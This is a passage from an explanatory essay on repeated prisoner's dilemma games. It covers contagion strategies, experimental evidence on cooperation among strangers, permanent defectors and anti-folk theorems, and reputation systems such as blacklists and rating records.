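The two results are compatible because García and van Veelen show that a population can always leave a cooperative state, while Nowak measures how much time it spends there. In his simulations with 1,000 players and a cost equal to 95% of the benefit, periods of defection lasted tens of thousands of generations when mutation was rare, but only a few hundred when 0.5% of updates were mutations.

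With strategies that remember two rounds and a cost of about 95% of the benefit, the median cooperation rate rose from 54% among 100 players to 97% among 1,000. Large populations make it harder for a single tit-for-tat mutant to spread, but with frequent mutation, reciprocators do not have to start from one individual.

The results also depend on which mutants can appear. When Nowak drew new strategies evenly from all the possibilities, without favouring extreme responses, many games did not reach the highest payoff. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, also found that mutation affected the outcome in a model with eight simple strategies and rare mutations. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy under a wide range of conditions when any strategy could turn into any other, but under a much narrower range when a mutation could change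 only one element, such as the first move. In the second case, a defector needed two separate changes to become a tit-for-tat player.

Nowak's results also provide little evidence about short relationships. When he let games end, they lasted 1,000 rounds on average, compared with five in the running example.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments broadly support the theory, but people usually need a higher δ than the basic threshold before most of them cooperate. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of fixed length. A greater chance of future rounds reduced opportunistic behaviour, and the effect was close to what theory predicts.

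Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the data from experiments of this kind. People were more likely to cooperate when cooperation could be an equilibrium, but cooperation became common only when it was a good choice even for players who were quite unsure what their partners would do. In their earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as players gained experience.

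The formula for the starting share also applies when a player is unsure of her partner. If her options are tit-for-tat and AllD, she should choose tit-for-tat only if she thinks the chance of a reciprocating partner is greater than x*. In the running example, cooperation is already an equilibrium at δ = 0.4, but she would have to be 75% sure of her partner. At δ = 0.8, 12.5% is enough. Economists call the range of beliefs that lead a player to defect, from 0 to x*, the basin of attraction of AllD.

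Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, describe the basin as a predictor, validated by experiments, of whether pairs end up cooperating, and extend it to games with more players. Embrey and colleagues found that it also accounts for much of the variation in early cooperation in games of fixed length. However, there is no sharp cut-off. Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment showed that cooperation may fail to take hold even when x* is below 50%, which means that cooperating is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to reciprocate or defect.

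People also adjust quickly when the continuation probability changes. Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018), in *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, had the same participants play one set of long games (high δ) and one set of short games (low δ). Most cooperated in the long games and defected in the short ones, regardless of the order. Those who moved from long games to short ones cooperated more than usual for the first few short games, while those who moved the other way cooperated at a high rate immediately.

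### A month of changing partners

*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports a twenty-day experiment in which participants stayed in the same community but got a new, anonymous partner after every ten-round game. Over the month they probably met each of the others seven or eight times without knowing it. The experiment does not test the δ threshold because every game had a known last round.

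The payoffs matched a donation game with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 2, plus 3 points per round for everyone. On the first day, more than 80% of participants cooperated in the first round. In at least 80% of their games after the first week, the persistent cooperators, about 40% of participants, kept cooperating until their partner defected. They earned less than the others from the second day onwards.

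Their persistence gave selfish players a reason to cooperate. Suppose everyone except the persistent cooperators defected from round 1. A selfish player who waited until round 10 to defect would gain 18 points against a persistent cooperator and lose 2 against anyone else. Waiting would therefore earn more on average if more than one partner in ten was a persistent cooperator, and nearly four in ten were. This explains why defection did not spread back to the first round, but not why the persistent cooperators accepted lower earnings. Mao and colleagues used a learning model to predict that a large enough minority of such people could sustain cooperation indefinitely.

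### Truces in the trenches

The best-known example from outside the laboratory is the "live and let live" system on the Western Front in the First World War, in which opposing units often avoided shooting to kill, for example at mealtimes. Axelrod discussed it in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), drawing on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's research into soldiers' diaries, letters and memoirs. He argued that because the front hardly moved, the same units faced each other long enough to answer restraint with restraint and attacks with attacks. Snipers sometimes fired repeatedly at one spot on a wall to show how accurately they could shoot. When a battalion left the line, its men told their replacements about the local arrangements, so a truce could continue under the new battalion. Many truces ended when headquarters ordered regular raids, which soldiers could not easily fake.

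The account fits the theory, but other explanations are possible. Nobody varied how long units faced each other, and quiet sectors may have been less important militarily. Soldiers may have been more likely to write about a truce than about an ordinary day of shooting. The raids brought new orders and new casualties, so the end of the truces does not show what a shorter relationship alone would have done.

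It is also unclear whether the soldiers faced a prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod assumed that each side gained from weakening the enemy, whatever the enemy did. But a soldier who fired could give away his position and draw fire in return. If holding fire was safer even on a single day, he had a reason to do it whether or not he expected to meet the same enemy again.

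## Can cooperation last when partners change and nobody is recognised?

In theory, cooperation can last if players respond to a defection by refusing to cooperate with anyone. Defection then spreads through the population and eventually reaches whoever started it. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that this threat can be enough to keep everyone cooperating. Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) showed how the punishment could be stopped, so that one mistake need not end cooperation permanently. Anonymous strangers cooperated less than 10% of the time in one experiment and about 60% of the time in another.

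### How one defection spreads

A player who uses the contagion strategy cooperates until she meets a defector or defects herself, and then defects against everyone from then on. Suppose Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan all use this strategy, with b = 3 and c = 1, and form new pairs at random each round. In round 1, Ann defects against Bob. She earns 3 and he loses 1, while Carol and Dan cooperate with each other and don't see the defection.

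In round 2, Ann and Bob both defect. They have a one-in-three chance of meeting each other, in which case both earn 0 and the defection spreads no further that round. Otherwise, one meets Carol and the other meets Dan. Ann and Bob then earn 3 each, and all four players defect from round 3 onwards.

With six players, defection takes at least one more round to reach everyone. Two players defect in round 2, and probably four in round 3. The table compares Ann's expected running total with that of a player in a population where everyone cooperates, for a game that lasts at least five rounds.

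| Round | Total if everyone cooperates | Ann's total, four players | Chance that all four defect | Ann's total, six players | Chance that all six defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.0 | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.0 | 0% | 5.4 | 0% |
| 3 | 6 | 5.7 | 67% | 6.8 | 0% |
| 4 | 8 | 5.9 | 89% | 7.3 | 64% |
| 5 | 10 | 6.0 | 96% | 7.5 | 90% |

Ann is ahead at first, but falls behind in round 3 with four players and in round 4 with six.

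### The incentive not to start

Ann can exploit each person only once, because anyone she cheats stops cooperating. Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, use this fact to simplify the calculation. If S is the number of cooperators that a defector can expect to meet before the game ends, defecting earns bS in total. Cooperating earns (b − c)/(1 − δ), so it is the better choice if

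(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ bS.

With four players, S = 1 + 2δ/(3 − δ). Ann is certain to meet a cooperator in round 1, and then has a two-thirds chance of meeting one in each round until everyone is defecting. At δ = 0.8, S is 1.73, so Ann earns 5.2 by defecting and 10 by cooperating.

The last column of the next table gives the δ that players would need if they recognised each other and each punished only the people who had cheated them.

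| Population | Defector's total at δ = 0.8 | Lowest δ for contagion | Lowest δ for personal punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 7.7 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Players who recognise nobody can sustain cooperation in shorter games than players who recognise everybody but punish only those who cheated them personally. At δ = 0.8, twelve anonymous players can cooperate, whereas personal punishment works only in populations of up to nine. Contagion is a stronger threat because a cheater eventually loses everyone's cooperation, but it also punishes people who did nothing wrong.

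The threat weakens as the population grows. In a very large population, Ann would meet almost only cooperators throughout the game, so defecting would earn her close to 15.

### The incentive to pass it on

The threat works only if people who meet a defector defect afterwards. Bob might prefer to keep cooperating, since this slows the spread of defection and leaves more cooperators for him to meet later. But he cannot stop the spread, because Ann keeps defecting.

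Suppose Bob cooperates once more in round 2 and defects from round 3 onwards. Cooperating costs him 1. With probability two thirds he meets Carol or Dan, who then continues to cooperate, while Ann cheats the other one. That leaves one cooperator in round 3. Bob has a one-in-three chance of meeting that player and earning 3, so the delay is worth

0.8 × 2/3 × 1/3 × 3 = 0.53.

This is less than 1, so Bob does better by defecting straight away. If the benefit of cooperation were 6 instead of 3, the delay would be worth 1.07 and he would rather cooperate. Raising the benefit of cooperation can therefore weaken the threat of defection that sustains it.

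More patience can also weaken the plain contagion strategy. Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, calculated both incentives for a population of 12. With the payoffs of the running example and random pairs, their figures imply that slowing the spread of defection is worth 0.87 at δ = 0.9 and 1.09 at δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.99, the strategy fails because players who have been cheated would no longer pass the defection on.

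Kandori avoided this difficulty by choosing the payoffs. For a population of any given size, players will pass a defection on if they lose enough by cooperating with a defector. Camera and Gioffré prove that a loss of N − 2 times the gain from mutual cooperation is always enough, however patient the players are. For 12 players in the running example, that would be a loss of 20, although the example's actual loss of 1 is enough at δ = 0.8.

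### Ending the punishment

Ellison's solution was to let the punishment end at random. Before each round, everyone sees the same random number, and if it is high enough, all players go back to cooperating. A defection then has consequences only until the next reset. Camera and Gioffré show that the incentives become those of a game in which δ is multiplied by the probability that the punishment continues.

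If there is a 19% chance of a reset before each round, the 12 players with δ = 0.99 face the same incentives as players with δ = 0.8. Slowing the spread of defection is then worth only 0.67, so they pass defections on, and they still have no incentive to start one. But resets also reduce the loss from starting a defection. If δ is already 0.8, a reset probability above about 12% would bring the product of δ and the probability of no reset below 0.70, and cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium.

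Ellison also extended the analysis to games without a public random signal. Players can instead divide the rounds among several separate games. With δ = 0.99, for example, they could agree that a defection in round 1 affects play only in rounds 23, 45 and so on. The chance that play continues for another 22 rounds is about 80%, so each of these games has the incentives of a game with δ = 0.8.

Ending the punishment also limits the damage from mistakes. If four players use the plain contagion strategy and each defects by accident in 1% of rounds, the first accident comes after about 25 rounds on average, and cooperation then never returns. Ellison proved that cooperation can survive rare mistakes, with payoffs close to those of full cooperation.

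### What patient players can achieve

The prisoner's dilemma suits contagion because defecting is both the punishment and the choice with the highest payoff in a single round. In other games, punishing may lower the punisher's own payoff, and players may want to share the gains from cooperation unequally. A folk theorem shows that, in these cases too, sufficiently patient players can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone.

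Kandori proved a folk theorem for communities in which each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes with their behaviour. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved a folk theorem that needs no labels, messages or public signals. It holds for almost any game, subject to a technical condition that roughly means players' payoffs can vary independently of each other. It also allows non-uniform matching, in which some pairs, such as neighbours, meet more often than others.

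This establishes what is possible for patient, fully rational players who all respond to incentives. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove that cooperation can become impossible if some players might defect whatever the incentives, under a condition on how many such players there may be. The folk theorem also leaves AllD as an equilibrium and doesn't show how players would choose between it and cooperation.

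### Why larger matching groups can help

Duffy and Xie kept the population at 12 but let players meet in groups of two, three, four, six or twelve. A cooperator still gives up c and creates a total benefit b, which the other members share equally. The table gives their results for δ = 0.7. Contagion is an equilibrium when c/b lies between the two values in a given row.

| Group size | Lowest c/b at which players pass a defection on | Highest c/b at which nobody starts one |
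|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.004 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.70 |

In the running example c/b is one third, which is just too high for pairs but well within the range for groups of three.

Larger groups help because they spread a defection faster. In pairs, the number of defectors can at most double each round, so one defection takes at least four rounds to reach all 12 players. In groups of six, it reaches five other players in the first round. The population then forms two new groups at random, and everyone has met a defector by the end of round 2 unless all six defectors land in the same group, which has a 1 in 462 chance. The first defector soon has nobody left to exploit, and a player who has been cheated can do almost nothing to slow the spread.

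When the group is the whole population, everyone sees every defection at once. The condition is then c/b ≤ δ, the same as for a fixed pair.

The advantage depends on how patient the players are. At δ = 0.3, moving from pairs to groups of three slightly raises the lowest c/b at which players pass a defection on. The advantage also depends on keeping the population the same size, since adding people slows contagion.

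### Fixed pairs against random pairs

Duffy and Ochs tested whether people would cooperate under these conditions. Their payoffs match a donation game with a benefit of 20 cents and a cost of 10, plus 10 cents per round for everyone. With δ = 0.9, contagion is an equilibrium for any even population from 2 to 30, so cooperation was possible in all their sessions.

In populations of 14, participants in fixed pairs cooperated 55% of the time and those in random pairs 7.5%. In the first round of the first game, 48% cooperated in fixed pairs and 43% in random pairs, a difference that chance could easily produce. As participants gained experience, cooperation in fixed pairs rose from 46% in the first half of a session to 63% in the second, while in random pairs it fell from 10.5% to 4.5%.

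Smaller populations did not increase cooperation much. Among six people, defection should spread back to the person who started it much sooner, but participants in random pairs still cooperated only 15% of the time, compared with 51% in fixed pairs. The difference between populations of six and 14 was not statistically significant.

In four further sessions, Duffy and Ochs switched the matching rule partway through. People who had learned to cooperate in fixed pairs largely stopped as soon as partners began to change, and people who had been defecting in random pairs immediately became much more cooperative when given fixed partners. Because the same people behaved very differently under the two rules, a lack of cooperative participants cannot explain the result.

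In random pairs, cooperation rose at the start of each new game, mainly because a few people kept cooperating in the first round. Many of them gave up as the session went on. Participants also saw the random number that decided whether the game would continue, and could have used it as Ellison's signal to start cooperating again, but they did not manage to restore cooperation this way.

### Anonymous groups of four

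Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, found much more cooperation. They placed participants in groups of four, re-paired them at random each round and told them nothing about their current partner. Each participant played five games, never sharing a group with the same person twice. Cooperation averaged 59.5% and rose from the first two games to the last two.

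| Experiment | Population | δ | b/c | Cooperation | Change with experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Ochs | 14 | 0.9 | 2 | 7.5% | 10.5% to 4.5% |
| Duffy and Ochs | 6 | 0.9 | 2 | 14.9% | 17.8% to 12.1% |
| Camera and Casari | 4 | 0.95 | 4 | 59.5% | 55.2% to 66.5% |

Camera and Casari suggest that their smaller groups, longer games and more generous payoffs explain the difference. All three strengthen the incentive to cooperate, but full cooperation was an equilibrium in both experiments. With Camera and Casari's payoffs and groups of four, the contagion strategy needs a δ of only 0.443 to sustain full cooperation.

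The experiments differ more in how much a player must trust the others. Suppose each of the other players either uses the contagion strategy or always defects. In the running example with four players, the contagion strategy earns 4.8 more than AllD if all three others use it too. If even one of them always defects, defection starts spreading in round 1 whatever the player does, and she would earn 1 more with AllD. She should therefore use the contagion strategy only if each of the others is more than 56% likely to use it. With the same payoffs and δ, this threshold is 12.5% in a fixed pair and about 74% in a population of six.

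The same calculation gives a threshold of about 26% for Camera and Casari's groups and 73% for Duffy and Ochs's populations of six. In Duffy and Ochs's populations, 56% of people cooperated in the first round of their first game, which is well above the first threshold but below the second. The calculation leaves out more forgiving strategies, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between them.

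People's stated intentions also fit this explanation. In three sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked 42 participants how many of the other 13 people in their session would have to cooperate in a single game before they would do so themselves. A third said they would never cooperate. The rest said they would if enough others did, and their median answer was eight. In the repeated games that followed, only 4% of choices were cooperative.

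### Playing against robots

In most sessions, Duffy and Xie removed the need to trust other people. Each participant in these sessions played in a population with 11 computer players and knew that the computers followed the contagion strategy. Other sessions had two or six people in each population of 12. Altogether 93 people took part, and δ was 0.75.

| People in the population | Group size | c/b | Highest c/b at which nobody starts a defection | Cooperation by people |
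|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 69% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 36% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 44% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 80% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 80% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 42% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 6% and 10% (two sessions) |

People who played only with computers behaved much as the theory predicts. They cooperated 69% to 80% of the time when cooperation was the better choice and 36% to 44% when it was not. With c/b at 0.5, moving from pairs to groups of six more than doubled cooperation, which reached 87% in the second half of the session. Participants may have copied the strategy described in the instructions, but copying cannot explain why group size mattered, because everyone read the same description.

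Cooperation collapsed when there were more people, although the incentives to use the contagion strategy had not changed. With two people in each population, three of the nine pairs always cooperated in the last three games and three always defected. With six people, cooperation almost always fell to zero after two or three rounds. The threat of defection spreading quickly makes cooperation easier to sustain in large groups, but the same fast spread means that one early defector can ruin it for everybody almost at once.

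### Coordination or reluctance to punish?

The collapse in these experiments seems to come mainly from the difficulty of coordinating. Duffy and Xie's participants could work out that cooperating was in their interest when they knew what the others would do, but stopped cooperating when they had to guess. They were also willing to pass defection on. In six of the eight sessions, people who had met a defector or defected themselves then defected 94% to 97% of the time. A purely selfish player would do the same, and many of the partners were computers, so this is limited evidence about punishment.

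Duffy and Ochs's results support the same conclusion. They told randomly paired participants what their partner had done in the previous round, so they could refuse to help a recent defector without punishing anyone else. The cooperation rate was still only 17%, which was not a statistically significant increase over the rate without this information.

However, people seem reluctant to punish strangers indiscriminately. Camera and Casari ran three other versions of their experiment with the same payoffs, matching and δ.

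| What participants could see or do | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| See only their own partner's choice | 59.5% |
| See everyone's choices, without names | 58.6% |
| See only their partner's choice, and pay 5 points to take 10 from that partner | 74.2% |
| See everyone's choices, with identity numbers | 81.5% |

Cooperation did not increase when participants could see everyone's choices, but it did when they could also see who had made each choice. In theory, seeing the choices should be enough to strengthen the threat of punishment, because the lowest δ for cooperation falls from 0.443 to 0.25 if all four players stop cooperating as soon as anyone defects. Once participants could identify each other, they tended to defect against people who had cheated them and largely ignored how their partner had treated others. Punishing only the people who cheated you is the weakest of these threats, since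 it requires a δ of at least 0.5, but cooperation was highest when participants could do it.

The effect of letting participants give up points to punish a partner also contradicts the theory. A selfish player would never punish, because the punisher loses 5 points and punishing does not speed up the spread of defection, so the threat should have had no effect. But cooperation was about 15 percentage points higher with the option than without it. The option let participants punish the person who had cheated them without defecting against everyone else.

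## What happens when some players always defect, and do smaller groups help?

A permanent defector is a player who defects whatever the incentives. One is enough to defeat the contagion strategy, because her defection spreads to everyone, as Ellison warned in 1994. Sugaya and Wolitzky later proved that in a large anonymous population with an uncertain number of permanent defectors, cooperation almost disappears under every strategy, however patient the other players are. Economists call this an anti-folk theorem.

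Smaller groups help, because a small group may contain no players who always defect. Information about who has defected also helps, if it spreads fast enough.

### Why it pays to imitate a permanent defector

Suppose each of 10,000 players has an independent 1% chance of being a permanent defector. The others are rational, meaning they do whatever earns them most. There are 100 permanent defectors on average, and about 95% of the time there are between 80 and 120.

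If Ann, a rational player, defects in every round, nobody can tell her from a permanent defector. When there are 100 real permanent defectors, the others behave as they would if there were 101. Because 101 is almost as likely as 100, they cooperate on average nearly as much as they would without her deception. Ann therefore receives almost as much help as before without giving any. To deter her, the others would have to cooperate much less for each extra defector, and a population that reacted so strongly would rarely cooperate at all.

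A simple case gives the numbers. Suppose the rational players could count the defectors at once and agreed to cooperate only if there were at most k of them. If Ann cooperates, she earns about 2 per round whenever there are at most k permanent defectors. If she imitates them, she earns about 3, but only when there are at most k − 1, because she adds one to the count. She therefore cooperates only if

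2 × P(at most k) ≥ 3 × P(at most k − 1),

which is the same as

P(at most k) ≤ 3 × P(exactly k).

With 10,000 players, the most likely number of permanent defectors has a probability of only about 4%. The rational players can cooperate at most about 12% of the time, whatever k they choose.

### The general limit

No other strategy does better, as Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, an earlier working paper, prove. They rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. G is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and L is what she loses by cooperating with a defector. The average payoff of rational players is then at most

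(1 + G)/min{G, L} × Δ,

where Δ is the detectability of one imitator, meaning how much she changes the probability distribution of the number of defectors. Dividing the running example's payoffs by 2 gives G = L = 0.5, so the limit is 3Δ. If each player's chance of being a permanent defector is independent, Δ is the probability of the most likely number of them. This is roughly 1/√(2πn), where n is the expected number.

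| Players | Expected permanent defectors (1%) | Δ | Highest average payoff, as a share of full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 37% | No limit |
| 1,000 | 10 | 12.6% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.0% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The continuation probability does not appear in the formula, so longer games and more patience cannot raise the limit. Better information about the past cannot raise it either, as long as players must choose without knowing anything about their current partner.

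These figures are upper bounds, and cooperation could be far lower. Under the contagion strategy, very patient players keep cooperating only if the population has no permanent defectors. In a population of 10,000, the chance of having none is less than one in a trillion trillion.

The damage comes from not knowing how many permanent defectors there are. If everyone knew that there were exactly 100, a 101st defector would expose the imitation, and patient players could punish it. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect, but have not proved, that rational players could then earn almost as much as if they always cooperated. In the running example, that would be 98.5% of the full-cooperation payoff, compared with at most 12% when 100 is only the average number of defectors.

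The theorem also covers populations in which some pairs meet slightly more often than others. In the running example, it holds if no pair is more than about 22% more likely to meet than any other. It therefore does not apply when neighbours mostly meet each other.

### The best size for a group

People can avoid some permanent defectors by splitting into smaller groups, but they have fewer people to trade with. Sugaya and Wolitzky weigh these two effects in the working paper but left this analysis out of the published article.

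Let ε be the chance that a player is a permanent defector, and suppose the value of full cooperation grows in proportion to the group's size N. Under the contagion strategy, a group of very patient players does well only if it has no permanent defectors, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N. The expected payoff is therefore proportional to N(1 − ε)^N. This is highest when N is about 1/ε, or 100 players if ε is 1%.

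A more forgiving strategy could let cooperation decline gradually with the number of defectors. In the running example, a permanent defector earns at least 1.5 times as much as a rational player. Each additional defector must therefore cut the rational players' payoff by at least a third to make imitating defectors unprofitable, however many there are. The best group size is then about 3/ε, or 300 players. Sugaya and Wolitzky conjecture that patient players can get arbitrarily close to these payoffs.

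The next table gives the expected payoff for ε = 1%, on a scale where full cooperation in a group of N is worth N.

| Group size | Contagion strategy | Conjectured best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 42 |
| 100 | 37 | 72 |
| 200 | 27 | 103 |
| 300 | 15 | 110 |
| 500 | 3 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 35 |

Even at the best group size, players expect only about 37% of what full cooperation would give them. The best size is smaller if each extra member adds less than the last. For example, if the value of cooperation grows with the square root of group size, the best group under contagion has 50 members instead of 100.

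The argument for a limited group size relies on a conjectured best strategy that must discourage players from imitating defectors even if they learn how many there are. If a strategy only has to discourage imitation on average, the proved limit is 3Δ, which falls with the square root of N while the value of full cooperation rises with N. That limit alone would allow groups to keep doing better as they grow, but Sugaya and Wolitzky do not know whether any strategy reaches it.

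### Impatience or permanent defectors?

In older models by economists such as Rachel Kranton and Avinash Dixit, people trust only a small circle because they meet outsiders too rarely to punish them. The circle grows when people are more patient. If players punish only those who cheated them personally, increasing the discount factor δ from 0.8 to 0.99 raises the largest cooperative population from 9 to 199.

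If some players always defect, even perfectly patient people have a reason to stay in small groups. The best group size for such people grows only when permanent defectors become rarer (when ε falls). Cooperation across a whole society needs both great patience and almost no permanent defectors. Impatience and the risk of meeting a permanent defector could both keep groups small. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by testing whether people trust a wider group when they deal with each other for longer or when they have less reason to fear that a stranger is dishonest.

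The share of permanent defectors may be much higher than 1%. In Duffy and Ochs's survey, a third of participants said they would never cooperate in a single game. If a third of people also always defected in repeated games, a population of six would have a 9% chance of containing no permanent defector, and a population of 14 would have a 0.3% chance. The best group size under contagion would then be two or three.

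The share of players who always defect is probably below a third. If it were a third, only 44% of random pairs would be free of permanent defectors, yet people in Duffy and Ochs's fixed pairs cooperated 63% of the time in the second half of a session. Presumably, some people who refuse to cooperate in a single game will cooperate when they expect to meet the same partner again.

### Recognising partners

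A player who recognises her partners can punish a permanent defector without punishing anyone else. How long the game must last then depends on how many other players learn of a defection, and how soon. These are rough figures for the running example with 10,000 players, 1% of whom always defect.

| What players know about a partner | Who punishes a defector | Expected rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
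| Nothing | Everyone, indiscriminately | No number is enough |
| Identity | Only the victims | 5,000 |
| Identity, and whom others have blacklisted | Everyone who has heard | 13 |
| Last move | The next partner | 2 |

If only victims punish, the game must last about as long as it would without permanent defectors. Even if players also punish people who cheated somebody else, the game cannot be too short relative to the population when players cannot talk. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove in *Communication and Community Enforcement* that cooperation then disappears as (1 − δ)N, the population divided by the expected number of rounds, becomes very large.

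Players who cannot talk can pass on information only through their moves. Each move carries one bit, since a player either cooperates or defects. Identifying the cheats among N players takes a number of bits, and therefore rounds, proportional to N. If the population is much larger than the number of rounds, the game usually ends before the information can help.

The earlier working paper proved the result only when (1 − δ)√N is large, so the later version rules out cooperation in many more cases. The result still concerns very large populations. With 1% permanent defectors in the running example, the formula in the proof sets no limit on cooperation until the population is about 7,000 times the expected number of rounds.

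### Sharing blacklists

News of a defection spreads much faster if partners can talk before they choose. Suppose each player keeps a blacklist of people who have defected against a rational player. New partners combine their lists, and each player defects against anyone on her list. The number of people who have heard about a defector can double each round, so the news could reach 10,000 people in as few as 14 rounds. Squaring the population to 100 million would only about double that time.

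Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that blacklists can sustain cooperation when (1 − δ) log N is small, meaning the game lasts much longer than news of cheating takes to spread. In the running example, an expected length of 13 rounds would be roughly enough. A cheater would exploit people for about the first dozen rounds, then lose nearly everyone's cooperation for the rest of the game.

Contagion spreads just as fast when players cannot talk, but they do not learn from it whom to punish. Messages therefore have to contain more than a general warning that somebody has cheated. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that in very large populations, players need to be able to send something like a yes-or-no verdict on each of a sizeable share of the members.

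The simple version of the strategy is only an approximate equilibrium, because players can sometimes gain slightly by departing from it. A player who defects against someone on her list could also end up on other people's lists. Players can avoid this by listing only those who defect while their partner cooperates.

A more serious problem arises if a player discovers that almost everyone always defects. If she and one other player are the only exceptions among 10,000 people, they meet about once every 10,000 rounds, so she has little reason to cooperate with him. Even the possibility of discovering this can undermine cooperation, because players start to worry about what others believe. Sugaya and Wolitzky solve this with a much more complicated strategy. All rational players cooperate in the first round to identify themselves, and they continue to cooperate only if they later establish that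 there were enough rational players.

People must also be willing to report honestly. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's more complicated strategy, players who pass on information gain nothing by lying about whether someone deserves punishment. But Ali and Miller (2021), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, find that when both sides of a trade are tempted to cheat, as in the prisoner's dilemma, traders will report cheats truthfully only if the volume of trade is low. When only one side is tempted, the need for honest reports does not limit trade. They therefore recommend arranging trades so that one side moves first or has its cooperation guaranteed from outside.

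Blacklists can work without verified identities. *Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (Deb, 2020) shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation if they announce a name before each transaction, even though nobody can check it. That result does not address permanent defectors, who might use false names to escape their reputations.

### Records of past play

Players do not need to know who a partner is if they can see what that partner did before. Helping people because they helped others is called indirect reciprocity. Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, proved that indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation in a large community even if players see only their partner's past moves, and not those of the partner's earlier partners.

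In the running example, suppose players always cooperate with someone who cooperated in the previous round, and cooperate with probability q with someone who defected. Cooperating costs a player 1 now but raises by 1 − q the chance that her next partner cooperates, which is worth 0.8 × 3 × (1 − q). The cost and the gain are equal when q is 7/12, or about 58%. At that value she is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever has happened before, so she has no reason to deviate from the rule.

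Permanent defectors do little harm here. If they make up 1% of the population, q hardly changes, and only about 1.7% of all moves are defections, including their own. The anti-folk theorem does not apply because players can treat partners differently based on their records.

Takahashi's result depends on players earning the same whatever they do, which leaves them no reason to look up a partner's record if doing so costs anything. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that the result fails with even a tiny cost. Awaya restores cooperation by letting partners talk to each other.

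Permanent defectors can give players a reason to use their partners' records. Someone who defected before is more likely to be a permanent defector, and so to defect again. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, Heller and Mohlin (2018) use this to support strategies similar to grim trigger. This works if defecting is more tempting against a defector than against a cooperator, because players then want to punish someone with a bad record. If defecting is more tempting against a cooperator, Heller and Mohlin show that permanent defectors make cooperation impossible. The donation game is exactly between these cases, because defecting saves c against either kind of partner.

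A strict rule also punishes people for a single bad entry in their record, even if it was an accident. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky studied more tolerant strategies, in which players stop cooperating with someone only after several recorded defections. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* adapts their model to joint projects that sometimes fail even when both partners cooperate. Greater tolerance protects unlucky cooperators but also gives permanent defectors more chances to exploit people.

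Online marketplaces rely on records of this kind, and Wolitzky describes two ways people get around them. Someone with a bad rating can leave and return under a new name. Established members can discourage this by treating newcomers less well until they prove themselves, but this also penalizes honest newcomers. People may also hesitate to leave a bad rating for fear of retaliation. A study of eBay transactions in 2006 and 2007 found strong evidence that sellers retaliated in this way, and in 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

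Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021) report an experiment with random matching in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*. They found that showing people their partners' past play may not by itself increase cooperation, and they estimate that some participants followed AllD, the strategy of always defecting.

### When shunning a defector is not enough

Recognising defectors helps only if other players can make them worse off than everyone else. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, extend the anti-folk theorem to players who know each other's identities. They call an action population dominant if anyone who takes it earns more than the population average, by an amount that grows with the share of players acting differently. If permanent defectors take such an action and their number is uncertain, rational players in a large population almost always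 take it too, however patient they are and however much they can see.

In the ordinary donation game, always defecting is not population dominant. The other players can refuse to help a known defector while still helping each other, which leaves the defector with a below-average payoff.

That changes if helping a partner also benefits everyone else. Suppose each act of cooperation costs the helper 1, gives the partner 3 and gives every other player X. A defector whom nobody helps directly still receives X each time. The average player gains more than X from the act only if X is less than (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If X is below 1, sufficiently patient players who see all past moves can sustain cooperation by shunning defectors. If X is above 1, a defector always does better than average, and cooperation collapses in a large population.

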